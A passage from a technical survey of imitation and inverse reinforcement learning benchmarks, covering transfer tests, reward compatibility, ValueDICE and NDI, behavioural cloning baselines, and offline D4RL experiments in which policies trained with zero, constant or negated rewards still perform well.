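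| Method | Demonstrations from | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL with chosen environments | 5 to 10 environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL with random environments | 5 to 10 environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL | 1 environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| RIME, a robust imitation method | 5 to 10 environments | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 |
| GAIL | 1 environment | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
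| Behavioural cloning | 1 environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Choosing the environments worked better than picking them at random in the maze and on Swimmer. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, random choice did about as well, so the gain there came from using several environments. Extra demonstrations from a single environment did not make up for the lack of variety. In the continuous maze, ordinary AIRL hardly improved as the number of demonstrations grew, while the version with chosen environments reached about 65 with 25 demonstrations and then levelled off.

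A transfer test can also be too easy, as in Swimmer, where plain copying beat every method that learned a reward. The changes to gravity and body shape evidently did not require a different way of swimming. The copied policies scored 110 and 130, which means they also outperformed the experts trained for the test environments. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained all the experts on a task for the same number of steps, and some of them were probably far from optimal.

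The approach needs a simulator for each unusual environment and an expert willing to act in it. It also takes a lot of compute, because the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. On the MuJoCo tasks, five rounds took half a day to a day on one machine.

### Reward compatibility

EPIC and expected value difference both need the true reward. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) propose a measure that needs only the demonstrations and the dynamics. They calculate how much less return the expert gets under a candidate reward than the best possible policy would. A smaller gap means the reward is more compatible with the expert.

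In their example, the expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and chooses the muffin. One candidate reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Another gives 0, 1 and 0. Both rank the cake above the muffin, so a test that requires the expert's choice to be optimal rejects both. But the muffin falls short of the best option by only 0.01 under the first reward and by 1 under the second, and the first better describes someone who eats muffins. Swapping the cake and soup values in the first reward would leave the gap at 0.01, which is correct because the demonstration doesn't show which of the two the expert prefers.

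Earlier theory aimed to estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the expert optimal. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this is impractical when there are many states. In their proof, a task lasts one step, and the reward is θ for action 1 and 0 for action 2 in every state. Any θ from 0 to 1 fits an expert who always takes action 1, but only θ = 0 fits if the expert takes action 2 in even one state. An algorithm that has not checked every state cannot tell these cases apart.

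Compatibility changes only slightly when the expert acts differently in one state, so it can be estimated from much less data. The CATY-IRL algorithm first explores the environment without any reward, until it can estimate the best possible return for any reward it is later given. For each candidate reward, it subtracts the average return of the expert's demonstrations from that estimate and accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. When the dynamics and rewards are linear in known features, the exploration needed depends on the number of features, not on the number of states. If the estimated difference is accurate to within ε, the algorithm can misjudge only rewards whose true difference is within ε of the threshold.

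The zero reward passes this test perfectly. Dividing the second muffin reward by 100 cuts its loss from 1 to 0.01 without changing the preferences the reward describes. A loss threshold can therefore separate good rewards from bad ones only when the candidates are of similar scale.

A reward's compatibility with demonstrations from one environment also does not show that it will transfer to another. A reward for passing the wall on the left is compatible with the expert in Fu and colleagues' original maze, but it would no longer be compatible if the demonstrations also came from the maze with the moved wall, where the expert passes on the right.

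## From 2019: saturated scores and a small set of tasks

Researchers who only want a policy that behaves like the expert do not need to test transfer or compare rewards. They mostly kept scoring policies as Ho and Ermon did, by running them on the expert's own robot. By 2020, the best method matched the expert on all five running robots from a single demonstration.

### Expert return from one demonstration

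GAIL needs new runs of its policy in every round, because its classifier compares the learner's current behaviour with the expert's. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, removed that need with a method called ValueDICE. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's. The calculation involves an unknown function x(s, a), whose best value is the logarithm of ρ_learner(s, a)/ρ_expert(s, a). Averaging x over the learner's behaviour would normally take new runs, so ValueDICE writes

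x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′),

where a′ is the learner's own next action. Along any run the terms cancel in pairs, as in potential shaping, and only ν at the first step remains. The average then requires starting states but no further runs.

ValueDICE trains its policy directly on ν, which works like a value function, so it never computes a reward. The implied reward is −x, which is zero for every state-action pair once the learner matches the expert, so a new agent could not learn from it.

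Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson tested ValueDICE on the standard MuJoCo robots with one expert trajectory and with ten. With one, it matched or beat DAC on every robot except Walker2d, while behavioural cloning usually failed to recover the expert's policy. With ten, behavioural cloning recovered it too.

*Imitation with Neural Density Models* (Kim, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) reported better results with one trajectory. Its method, neural density imitation (NDI), estimates how often the expert visits each state-action pair. It then trains a policy with RL, using the logarithm of that estimate as a fixed reward, plus a bonus for visiting varied states. The scores below are calculated from average returns over five runs, for the better of two versions of NDI.

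| Robot | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | ValueDICE | NDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| Walker2d | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Ant | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Humanoid | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

A later method can score higher than NDI only by beating the expert. On Humanoid, the score is also hard to interpret, because the expert's average return was only 5,417 and a robot that stands still would score 0.92.

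A higher score can come from worse imitation. When Kim and colleagues made the variety bonus very small, NDI's return on HalfCheetah rose from 4,511 to 5,697, or 1.35 on the normalised scale, but the KL divergence between its actions and the expert's almost doubled. They suggest that the policy ran faster than the expert because it had concentrated on the expert's most typical movements.

NDI does have a reward that can be examined, because its density estimate stays fixed during RL. Kim and colleagues drew states at random from the range covered by the demonstrations and found that the estimate rose with forward speed on every robot except Humanoid. They take this as a sign of a good estimate, since the true reward also rises with speed. The two should differ above the expert's speed, though, because a density estimate falls where the expert never goes, while the true reward keeps rising.

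### What subsampling takes away

Ho and Ermon had kept about one state-action pair in 20, but Kim and colleagues kept all of them, reasoning that people collecting real demonstrations rarely discard so much data and that full trajectories were enough to tell the methods apart.

The choice affects scores in the corridor from earlier. The expert's run covers cells 1 to 5, so a learner that simply copies the full run presses right everywhere and earns the maximum value of 6.56. If it receives only every second pair, it presses right in cells 1, 3 and 5 but has to guess in cells 2 and 4, which lowers its value to 4.63, a normalised score of 0.66. A learner that can act in the corridor and compare its visits with the expert's does not have to guess, because pressing left in cell 2 would take it back to cell 1, and it would then visit cell 1 more often than the expert did.

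*Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains why full trajectories help behavioural cloning so much on the MuJoCo robots. The usual argument that its errors compound assumes that the learner can make a mistake at every step. If the dynamics are deterministic, a learner that starts where the expert started and copies each action will visit only states the expert visited, so it can go wrong only by starting somewhere new. The proven bound on the value lost then grows linearly with episode length, compared with quadratically under random dynamics.

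MuJoCo's dynamics are almost deterministic and its robots start in nearly the same position every time, so its tasks come close to this ideal case. Subsampling changes this by leaving out most of the states between the start and the end of a run. Li and colleagues add that subsampling has little effect on adversarial methods, which can train in the omitted states.

This gives subsampling a purpose that Kim and colleagues' objection does not address. A high score with full trajectories may only show that the learner can replay a recording, whereas subsampling makes the learner work out what to do between the recorded pairs. Li and colleagues also disagree with them about how realistic subsampling is, and say that demonstrations with gaps are common in real applications.

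Subsampling makes a task harder only indirectly, because the robot, its starting position and its dynamics stay as predictable as before. Li and colleagues prefer benchmarks with random dynamics and varied starting states, where even a full recording would not show the learner what to do at every step.

### Behavioural cloning catches up

Li and colleagues doubted that ValueDICE could really beat behavioural cloning without acting in the environment. It had done so from one trajectory, but earlier theory had shown that, in the worst case, no method limited to recorded data can do much better than cloning.

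They found that cloning did well early in training and then got worse, which is a sign of overfitting. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, stopped this. With one full trajectory, cloning then nearly matched the expert and did as well as ValueDICE. ValueDICE already used a different penalty, orthogonal regularisation, and performed poorly without it.

Missing regularisation may not be the whole explanation, because Kostrikov and colleagues write that they gave cloning the same regularisation as ValueDICE's policy in this comparison. Li and colleagues also used a different kind of clone, a network that outputs one action, while the earlier clone learned how much to vary its actions as well. They observed that learning the variation in the same network hurt cloning badly.

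They also argue that ValueDICE is closely related to cloning when it learns only from recorded data, because its objective then gives no guidance about states the expert did not visit. For a simplified case with a finite number of states and a discount factor of 0, they prove that the cloned policy is an optimal solution to ValueDICE's objective. They prove a stronger result for a similar method and expect the same for other adversarial methods that learn without interaction.

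Li and colleagues' last experiment gave ValueDICE access to the simulator and ten trajectories, subsampled to one state-action pair in 20. ValueDICE failed and DAC still worked, although ValueDICE had been the more efficient of the two with one full trajectory. The choice between full and subsampled trajectories therefore determined which method did better. Li and colleagues believe that ValueDICE fails because it lacks a target network, a slowly changing copy of the value network that stabilises training in DAC.

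Cloning also did well in PyBullet, an open alternative to MuJoCo. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) report that with 25 trajectories, cloning earned 2,083 on HalfCheetah and 2,526 on Ant, compared with 2,154 and 2,585 for the experts. They conclude that there is little covariate shift, meaning that the cloned policy ends up in much the same states as the expert. Li and colleagues' analysis could explain why.

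Cloning needed plenty of data for this. On HalfCheetah, Swamy and colleagues got a strong policy from far fewer trajectories with their own method, AdRIL, which trains the learner in the simulator and rewards it for matching the expert's state-action pairs. They attribute this to letting the learner see the consequences of its actions.

These results conflict on how well cloning works from one full trajectory. It scored 0.34 to 0.67 on four of the robots in Kim and colleagues' tests, but nearly matched the expert in Li and colleagues'. Both teams used full trajectories, so subsampling cannot explain the difference. Regularisation and the form of the policy probably explain at least part of it. A weak cloning baseline on these robots is therefore poor evidence that a task requires a learned reward.

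### Cutting the data to the minimum

Later work used less data, which made the methods' scores differ again. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) gave each learner only part of one trajectory. They used the fewest state-action pairs from which their baseline IRL algorithms could still learn: 50 for Ant, 100 for Humanoid and 600 for Hopper.

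Hopper needed six times as many pairs as Humanoid, although it has 11-dimensional observations and Humanoid has 376-dimensional ones. The amount of data a baseline needs is evidently a poor guide to a robot's complexity. The rule also affects the comparison, because it guarantees that an IRL baseline learns something but does not guarantee this for behavioural cloning.

The experiment compared three versions of one IRL algorithm, which began practice runs at the normal starting position, at states from the expert's data, or at states from a mixture of expert data and noisier recordings. The experiment did not allow placing the robot directly in a chosen state, so a cloned policy first ran for a random number of steps to get it there.

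Even with very little data, the learners' results depended partly on cloning and improved when the cloned policy was better. On Humanoid the cloned policy was poor, and starting practice elsewhere gave no visible benefit.

### Ten papers, mostly one kind of task

The table lists ten papers from 2016 to 2025 that tested imitation or reward learning on simulated robots. Scores are normalised unless otherwise noted.

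| Work | Tasks | Expert data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finn and colleagues, 2016 | Steering a point, reaching, inserting a peg | 20 to 32 demonstrations | Guided cost learning generally handled harder tasks than two earlier methods |
| Ho and Ermon, 2016 | Five running robots, Reacher, three classic control tasks | 4 to 25 trajectories on most robots, about 50 pairs each | Hopper with 4 trajectories: GAIL 1.01, cloning 0.01 |
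| Baram and colleagues, 2016 | Hopper, Walker2d | 4 to 25 trajectories, described as 1,000 steps each | Hopper with 4 trajectories: ahead of GAIL by 1.5% of the expert's return |
| Brown and colleagues, 2019 (T-REX) | HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant | 9 to 40 ranked runs by weak policies | HalfCheetah with 24 runs: 1.6 times the distance of the best demonstration |
| Kostrikov and colleagues, 2019 | Standard MuJoCo robots | 1 or 10 full trajectories | Cloning usually fails with 1 and matches the expert with 10 |
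| Kim and colleagues, 2020 | Five running robots | 1 full trajectory | NDI 0.97 to 1.08, cloning 0.04 to 0.67 |
| Swamy and colleagues, 2021 | HalfCheetah and Ant in PyBullet | 5 to 25 trajectories | Cloning earns 97% and 98% of the expert's return with 25 |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | MuJoCo running robots | 1 full trajectory, or 10 with one pair in 20 | Cloning nearly matches the expert with 1 full trajectory; ValueDICE fails with subsampled ones |
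| Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2024 | Maze, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, with changes between training and test | 50 demonstrations | Cloning 1.30 on Swimmer, −0.14 on HalfCheetah |
| Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, 2025 | Ant, Humanoid, Hopper | 50, 100 and 600 pairs | No benefit from new starting points on Humanoid |

Nine of the ten papers, all but the guided cost learning paper, include robots rewarded mainly for moving forward. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant appear repeatedly. Someone who had never seen a demonstration could describe most of the reward for each of these robots as "go forward, and don't fall over". A method biased towards steady forward movement would score well on all of them, so its scores on five robots would be far fewer than five independent pieces of evidence.

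The ranking of methods depends heavily on the data, as the cloning results show. On Hopper, cloning does very badly with four subsampled trajectories. With one full trajectory it is mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on who trained it, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that it matches the expert with ten. The order of GAIL and ValueDICE also varies between papers. Kostrikov and colleagues report that GAIL made no progress within their limit on practice steps, while in Kim and colleagues' tests GAIL scored higher than ValueDICE on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. A claim that one method beats another on these robots means little without the number of pairs, the spacing between them and the amount of practice.

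### Attempts to widen the set

Giving the learner a different body from the expert's can make replaying a recording useless. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues did this in a separate experiment with 100,000 expert pairs, so the difficulty did not come from a shortage of data. The Humanoid expert had the standard body. The learner's hips could bend between 0 and 30 degrees instead of −25 and 5, its left knee also had a different range, and its right thigh was 50% larger. They changed Ant's joints and legs similarly.

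Behavioural cloning did badly on the altered robots. An IRL learner improved faster when its practice runs began at states from a policy trained on the new body. The runs could not begin at the expert's states, because the simulator would have had to deform the robot to place it there. Replay cannot solve this test, although the task is still to move forward.

In another variation, an ant had to reach the end of a small maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. Among the interactive learners, only the one that practised from states on the open route succeeded. The designers also helped every IRL method by giving its classifier only the ant's horizontal position along the maze, since the expert's sideways position would have been misleading. Like the 64 regions of Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, this feature suited the true reward.

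Swamy and colleagues built a task that exposes a weakness the running robots do not test. A drone has to fly through a forest, and the expert swerves left around some trees and right around others. A policy that copies the average action flies straight into the first tree. DAgger, an older method that asks the expert for corrections along the way, does not help, because the learner averages those as well. The drone got much further when the learner compared two chosen quantities with the expert's, a warning of an imminent crash and the size of the change in heading, because neither depends on which way the drone swerves.

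LocoMuJoCo, which Al-Hafez, Zhao and colleagues released in 2023 as a benchmark for imitating locomotion, is the most direct attempt to replace the Gym robots. It includes four-legged robots, two-legged robots and human models driven by muscles. Some of its demonstrations come from trained experts, as in the older tests, and others from motion capture of people, whose bodies differ from the robots'. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite LocoMuJoCo when explaining why a robot cannot reproduce human movement exactly, but ran their own tests on altered Gym robots.

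LocoMuJoCo has a much wider range of bodies and demonstration sources than the Gym set, but it is still a locomotion benchmark. Its motion capture data, like Abbeel and Ng's five driving styles, comes with no true reward to compare with the learned one.

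## From 2020: D4RL datasets and tests with wrong rewards

Most methods tested on the running robots practise in the simulator for millions of steps. In offline RL, the learner can't practise and has to learn a policy from a fixed file of recorded behaviour. Copying the file is enough if an expert produced it, but if it mixes good and bad behaviour, the learner needs a way to tell them apart. A reward provides one, so offline datasets look like a good place to test learned rewards. The most widely used are in D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning), which Fu and colleagues released in 2020.

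### Seven domains of recorded behaviour

Each D4RL task pairs a dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator that scores the policy learned from the data. Fu and colleagues decided against real-world data because it makes scoring difficult. If a policy acts differently from the recorded one, researchers have to run it in the real system or estimate its performance statistically. In a 2017 advertising competition with an exceptionally large dataset, such estimates were so noisy that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

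| Domain | Task | Who produced the recordings | What earns a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Move a ball to a fixed goal | A planner heading for random goals | The planner's controller |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot to a goal | A trained walker that follows the planner | Estimated maximum |
| Gym-MuJoCo | Run with Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d | RL agents of varying skill | A fully trained RL agent |
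| Adroit | Use a 24-joint hand on a pen, door, hammer or ball | People, clones of people, an RL expert | A clone improved with RL |
| FrankaKitchen | Put kitchen objects into a set arrangement | People | Estimated maximum |
| Flow | Steer automated cars to keep traffic moving | A model of human drivers, or random control | The hand-designed controller |
| CARLA | Drive a simulated car from camera images | Hand-designed controllers | Estimated maximum |

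The three robots in the Gym-MuJoCo domain are the ones that IRL researchers already used. Fu and colleagues trained agents on the true reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm, and each robot has up to five kinds of dataset:

- **Random:** a million steps from a randomly initialised policy.
- **Medium:** a million steps from an agent whose training stopped partway.
- **Medium-replay:** everything the agent did in training until it reached the medium level, which is 100,000 to 200,000 steps.
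- **Medium-expert:** two million steps, half from an expert and half from a weaker policy.
- **Expert:** steps from a near-optimal policy.

In the mazes, the recorded ball travels between random goals, but the learner is tested on finding the shortest route to one particular goal. The file may contain a route from A to B and another from B to C, which the learner has to combine to get from A to C. Fu and colleagues call this stitching. The "mixed" kitchen dataset poses a similar problem, because no recording in it completes the whole task.

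Ordinary RL fails on most of these files, even when they contain expert behaviour. The algorithm estimates values for actions that aren't in the data, and it can't try them to find out when an estimate is too high. Fu and colleagues ran SAC on the medium-expert data without letting it act, and it scored less than 2 out of 100 on all three robots. Offline RL algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions or assign low values to all others. Researchers call this pessimism, and it greatly affects tests of learned rewards.

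### What a score of 100 stands for

D4RL reports the normalised score multiplied by 100. Its experts are much stronger than those in the earlier imitation tests. On HalfCheetah, the reference agent earns 12,135, whereas Ho and Ermon's expert earned 4,463. If the two environments are otherwise the same, Ho and Ermon's expert would score only about 38 in D4RL. A Hopper that stands still and keeps its balance for a full episode scores about 31, and a Walker2d that does the same scores about 22.

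Fu and colleagues also set rules for tuning. Earlier researchers had tuned their algorithms by running policies in the simulator, which is impossible for someone who has only recorded data. D4RL therefore designates some tasks for tuning and others for the final score. For example, researchers may tune on HalfCheetah's datasets and then report results on Hopper's. Studies of learned rewards have not always followed this rule.

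### Hiding the reward and relabelling the data

D4RL's files contain the true reward of every step. An offline IRL test removes these rewards and asks a method to replace them:

1. The researchers delete the rewards from the dataset.
2. The method learns a reward function from a few demonstrations or from comparisons between recordings.
3. The learned function assigns a new reward to every recorded step.
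4. An offline RL algorithm trains a policy on the relabelled file.
5. The researchers run the policy in the simulator and score it with the true reward.

As with T-REX, the final policy trains on a finished reward, so the score could in principle depend on it.

Methods differ mostly in the second step. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reviews several of them. One of the earliest, ORIL (Zolna and colleagues, 2020), trains a classifier to separate expert data from other data and uses its output as the reward. The comparison data never change, so this reward does not fade during training as GAIL's does. With the best possible classifier, a step that is twice as common in the expert data as in the other data gets an output of 2/3 throughout training.

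Another method, from 2023, extends maximum-entropy IRL to offline data. A simpler method from the same year gives expert steps one reward and all other steps another, without learning a reward function. If a method that learns a reward does not score higher than this one, learning the reward has not improved the score.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, learn the reward from choices between pairs of recorded snippets, so no new robot runs are needed. They use the same ranking probability as T-REX. Their method, OPRL, trains several reward networks from different starting values and selects the pair on which the networks disagree most for the next choice. If a fraction p of the networks ranks the first snippet higher, the disagreement is p(1 − p). With seven networks, a 4–3 split gives 0.24, a 6–1 split 0.12 and a unanimous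 vote 0.

In most of the OPRL tests, a program that knew the true returns answered the questions. With 10 to 15 answers in the mazes and more on HalfCheetah, the learned rewards often led to policies about as good as those trained on the true reward. A control is needed to tell whether this is strong evidence that OPRL recovers rewards from very little data.

### True, average and zero rewards

Shin and colleagues had in fact run a control first. They took 17 D4RL datasets and trained policies on the true reward, on a reward of zero for every step, and on a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. They tried four offline RL algorithms and published a full table for one of them, advantage-weighted regression (AWR). To summarise the effect of losing the reward, they calculated a degradation percentage:

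100 × max(T − best, 0) / (T − worst),

where T is the return with the true reward, and "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest returns among the average reward, the zero reward and a random policy.

On maze2d-umaze, the smallest maze, the policy trained with the true reward earned a return of 104.4, compared with 56.5 for the average reward, 55.0 for the zero reward and 49.5 for a random policy. The degradation is (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5), or about 87%, so most of the policy's gain over random behaviour depended on the reward. On halfcheetah-medium, the returns were 4,096 for the true reward, 3,984 for the average, 3,898 for zero and −286 for a random policy. The degradation is 112/4,382, or about 2.6%, so the reward made little difference on this dataset.

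| Dataset | Degradation | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 87.3% | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 |
| maze2d-medium | 86.3% | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 |
| flow-merge-random | 57.7% | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 |
| halfcheetah-random | 20.0% | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 2.5% | −285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 |
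| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 11.4% | −285.8 | 560.5 | 401.7 | 669.9 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 0% | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 |
| hopper-medium | 0% | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 |
| hopper-expert | 0% | 18.3 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 |

Only five of the 17 datasets reached Shin and colleagues' threshold of 20%: the two mazes, the merging traffic, halfcheetah-random and the "complete" kitchen dataset. On six datasets, training with the average reward gave better results than training with the true one.

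The control changes how OPRL's results should be interpreted. The next table puts OPRL and the control on a scale where the true reward gets 100 and a random policy gets 0. The column for the average reward is calculated from the returns above.

| Dataset | Average reward | OPRL, random questions | OPRL, most disputed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 13 | 78 | 94 |
| maze2d-medium | −16 | 72 | 86 |
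| halfcheetah-random | 80 | 96 | 114 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 97 | 102 | 103 |
| hopper-medium | 104 | 90 | 94 |
| hopper-expert | 108 | 69 | 93 |

A score of 94 on maze2d-umaze is good evidence that the learned reward contains information about the goal. The same score on hopper-medium is lower than the score from a constant reward. The mazes are therefore the only strong evidence in this table, but a researcher who reported only OPRL's score would give both datasets equal weight.

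### Where the constant gets its information

Shin and colleagues explain part of the result from AWR's formula. AWR is a weighted form of behavioural cloning. It chooses the policy π that maximises the average over the dataset of

log π(a|s) · exp((R − V(s))/β),

where R is the return recorded after taking action a in state s, V(s) is the average return from that state, and β controls how strongly the weights differ. Actions that led to better returns than usual count more. If every reward is zero, R and V are both zero, every weight is 1, and what remains is ordinary cloning.

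A non-zero constant is also harmless if all recordings have the same length, but it carries information if some end early. For example, with a constant reward of +1 and a discount factor of 0.99, two recorded Hopper runs might pass through the same state. One falls after 20 more steps and has a return of 18, while the other continues for 100 steps and has a return of 63. With β = 20, AWR weights the second run's action e^2.26 ≈ 10 times as heavily, so AWR learns to copy the run that stayed up longer.

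The published returns fit this explanation. On all five Hopper datasets, returns were 28 to 229 points higher with the average reward than with the zero reward. HalfCheetah's recordings all have the same length, and neither constant was consistently better on them. This effect is the offline form of the termination bias that online learners exploit.

### A weak learner can hide the effect of a reward

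Shin and colleagues conclude that datasets with only expert behaviour need no reward, because a trivial one often leads to expert performance, but their own figures do not show expert performance. With the true reward, AWR earned 468 on halfcheetah-expert, compared with 4,096 on the much weaker halfcheetah-medium data (about 6 and 35 in D4RL's scores). A degradation of 0% on halfcheetah-expert may therefore mean only that the learner failed with every reward.

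Fu and colleagues' results also support this. Their run of AWR on halfcheetah-medium-expert scored 6,267, over nine times the 670 in Shin and colleagues' table. On halfcheetah-medium, the two teams' scores were similar, at 4,366 and 4,096. So the problem seems specific to the datasets that contain expert data, although different dataset versions or settings could also contribute.

The rows near the threshold are fragile too. On halfcheetah-random, the true reward led to a return of 11. A HalfCheetah that stands still and sends no motor commands earns 0, so the 20% degradation is a difference between two policies that both barely moved forward.

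The kitchen returns are all 0.5 or less, while a cloned policy in Fu and colleagues' tests earned 1.4 on the "complete" dataset. The table gives a degradation of 16.7% for the "mixed" kitchen data, but the formula gives 0%, because the average reward led to a higher return than the true reward. The 16.7% may belong to the neighbouring "partial" dataset.

A degradation percentage is informative only if the learner does well with the true reward, as it does on the maze and medium datasets. The claim about expert data had to be tested with stronger learners, which Li and colleagues did the same year.

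### How pessimism can find a good policy without a reward

AWR with a zero reward can only copy the recorded behaviour, but more pessimistic algorithms can do better than that behaviour without any useful reward. In the five-cell corridor, for example, suppose an agent presses the two buttons at random and a supervisor stops each recording as soon as the agent presses left. The file contains many presses to the right, including some against the wall in cell 5, and no information about what happens after a press to the left.

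A pessimistic learner assigns low values to anything the file does not cover. Suppose it assigns −20, twice the lowest possible return, to whatever follows a left press, and every reward in the file is replaced with zero. Pressing right forever then has a value of 0, and pressing left has a value of 0.9 × (−20) = −18. The learner therefore always presses right and earns 6.56 under the true reward, the highest possible value. A clone copies the random presses and earns 0.95.

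Even the negated reward, −1 for every step on the marked cell, gives the same policy. Staying in cell 5 has a value of −10, but pressing left to leave it has a value of −1 − 18 = −19. An online RL learner would quickly find out that pressing left is safe and avoid the marked cell.

The result depends on where the recordings stop. If the supervisor lets them continue after a left press, the file covers every action, and pessimism no longer makes the learner prefer any of them. With a zero reward, all policies score the same, and choosing among them at random earns 0.95. With the negated reward, the learner avoids cell 5 and earns 0.

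Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the return, under whatever reward it receives, without leaving the states and actions in the data. Unlike cloning, this requires planning ahead, because an action that is common in the data can still lead, some steps later, to states the data doesn't cover.

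The constraint produces good behaviour only if the data are favourable, a property that Li and colleagues call positive bias. The bias is high when every policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward also does well on the true one. They describe two common sources:

- **Length bias:** longer recordings are also better ones. This happens when falls end an episode, or when researchers stop runs that are going badly.
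- **Expert bias:** if an optimal policy produced all the data, staying within them means acting optimally.

An expert who sometimes makes bad moves can remove the second kind, because the data then includes the bad moves too. Cloning may still work, since it copies actions in proportion to how often the expert took them.

### Sixteen thousand agents

Li and colleagues tested this on 15 D4RL datasets for the three running robots and on 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. They replaced the true reward with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, or with its own negative.

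They used five algorithms and could prove the survival instinct for two of them, ATAC and PSPI. Two others, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL), are popular with practitioners. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts the next action in a recording that reaches a given return. They trained about 16,000 agents, including tuning runs.

The next table shows how long ATAC's Hopper and Walker2d policies stayed upright, in steps out of 1,000.

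| Dataset | Recorded runs | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 22 | 93 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| hopper-medium | 457 | 541 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 197 | 345 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |
| walker2d-medium | 840 | 895 | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 276 | 313 | 923 | 968 | 968 | 817 |

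In the random Hopper data, the robot falls after about 22 steps. When ATAC was trained on these data with a reward that penalises staying up and moving forward, its robot stayed up for 959 steps on average. A constant negative reward teaches the robot to fall at once in online RL, but in offline RL a fall takes the robot outside the data, and pessimism gives that a lower value than standing, even with the penalty.

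In some of these datasets, good recordings differ from bad ones mainly in how long the robot stays up. In hopper-medium, for example, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. ATAC and PSPI generally performed well with wrong rewards on hopper-random, hopper-medium and walker2d-medium, and in a few cases better than with the true reward.

The expert datasets gave a similar result. All five algorithms reached expert level on walker2d-expert and halfcheetah-expert with every wrong reward. This is much stronger evidence for Shin and colleagues' conclusion about expert data than their own experiment. On hopper-expert, ATAC, PSPI and the decision transformer also did well, while IQL and CQL scored lower.

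Wrong rewards generally did worse than the true one on hopper-medium-replay and walker2d-medium-replay. These datasets contain the behaviour of many policies, so a robot can stay within the data in many ways, including slow ones. Robots trained with ATAC still stayed up for more than 800 steps, but they needed the true reward to pick out the better ways of moving.

HalfCheetah's episodes never end early, so its data have no length bias. Except on the expert data, training with wrong rewards mostly did no better than behavior cloning. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, where the recorded runs range from very poor to expert, performance fell as the reward became more misleading.

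### Falls, tuning and other influences on the control

Whenever Li and colleagues used a wrong reward, they deleted the moment of falling from the Hopper and Walker2d data so that an agent could not stay within the data by falling. The wrong-reward runs therefore differ from the ordinary ones in both the reward and the data. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues also trained agents on the true reward with the falls removed. The scores below are for CQL, on D4RL's scale.

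| Dataset | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| walker2d-medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 57.2 | – | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 48.2 | – | 34.2 | 33.1 | 32.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 75.2 | – | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

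CQL scores 81.4 on walker2d-medium with the true reward, 2.0 with a zero reward, and 2.1 with the true reward once the falls are removed. Its score evidently depends more on the falls than on the reward, so the drop with a zero reward isn't proof that the dataset needs a reward. ATAC and PSPI did about equally well with and without the falls, so their results are a cleaner test. HalfCheetah never falls, so its rows compare only the rewards. On halfcheetah-medium, the first 43 points come from imitation, and the true reward adds about 14.

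Li and colleagues also used the true reward for tuning. For every dataset and wrong reward, they tried up to four settings of each algorithm except the decision transformer, and kept the one with the best normalised score. Even a policy trained with all rewards set to zero therefore benefited a little from the true reward. To reduce the role of luck, Li and colleagues reported results from ten new training runs that were not used for tuning.

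Some results remained unstable. With random rewards on hopper-medium-expert, PSPI averaged 101.1 in tuning and 58.8 in the final runs. A user without the true reward could not tune this way, so the published scores are closer to what is possible with a wrong reward than to what a user should expect.

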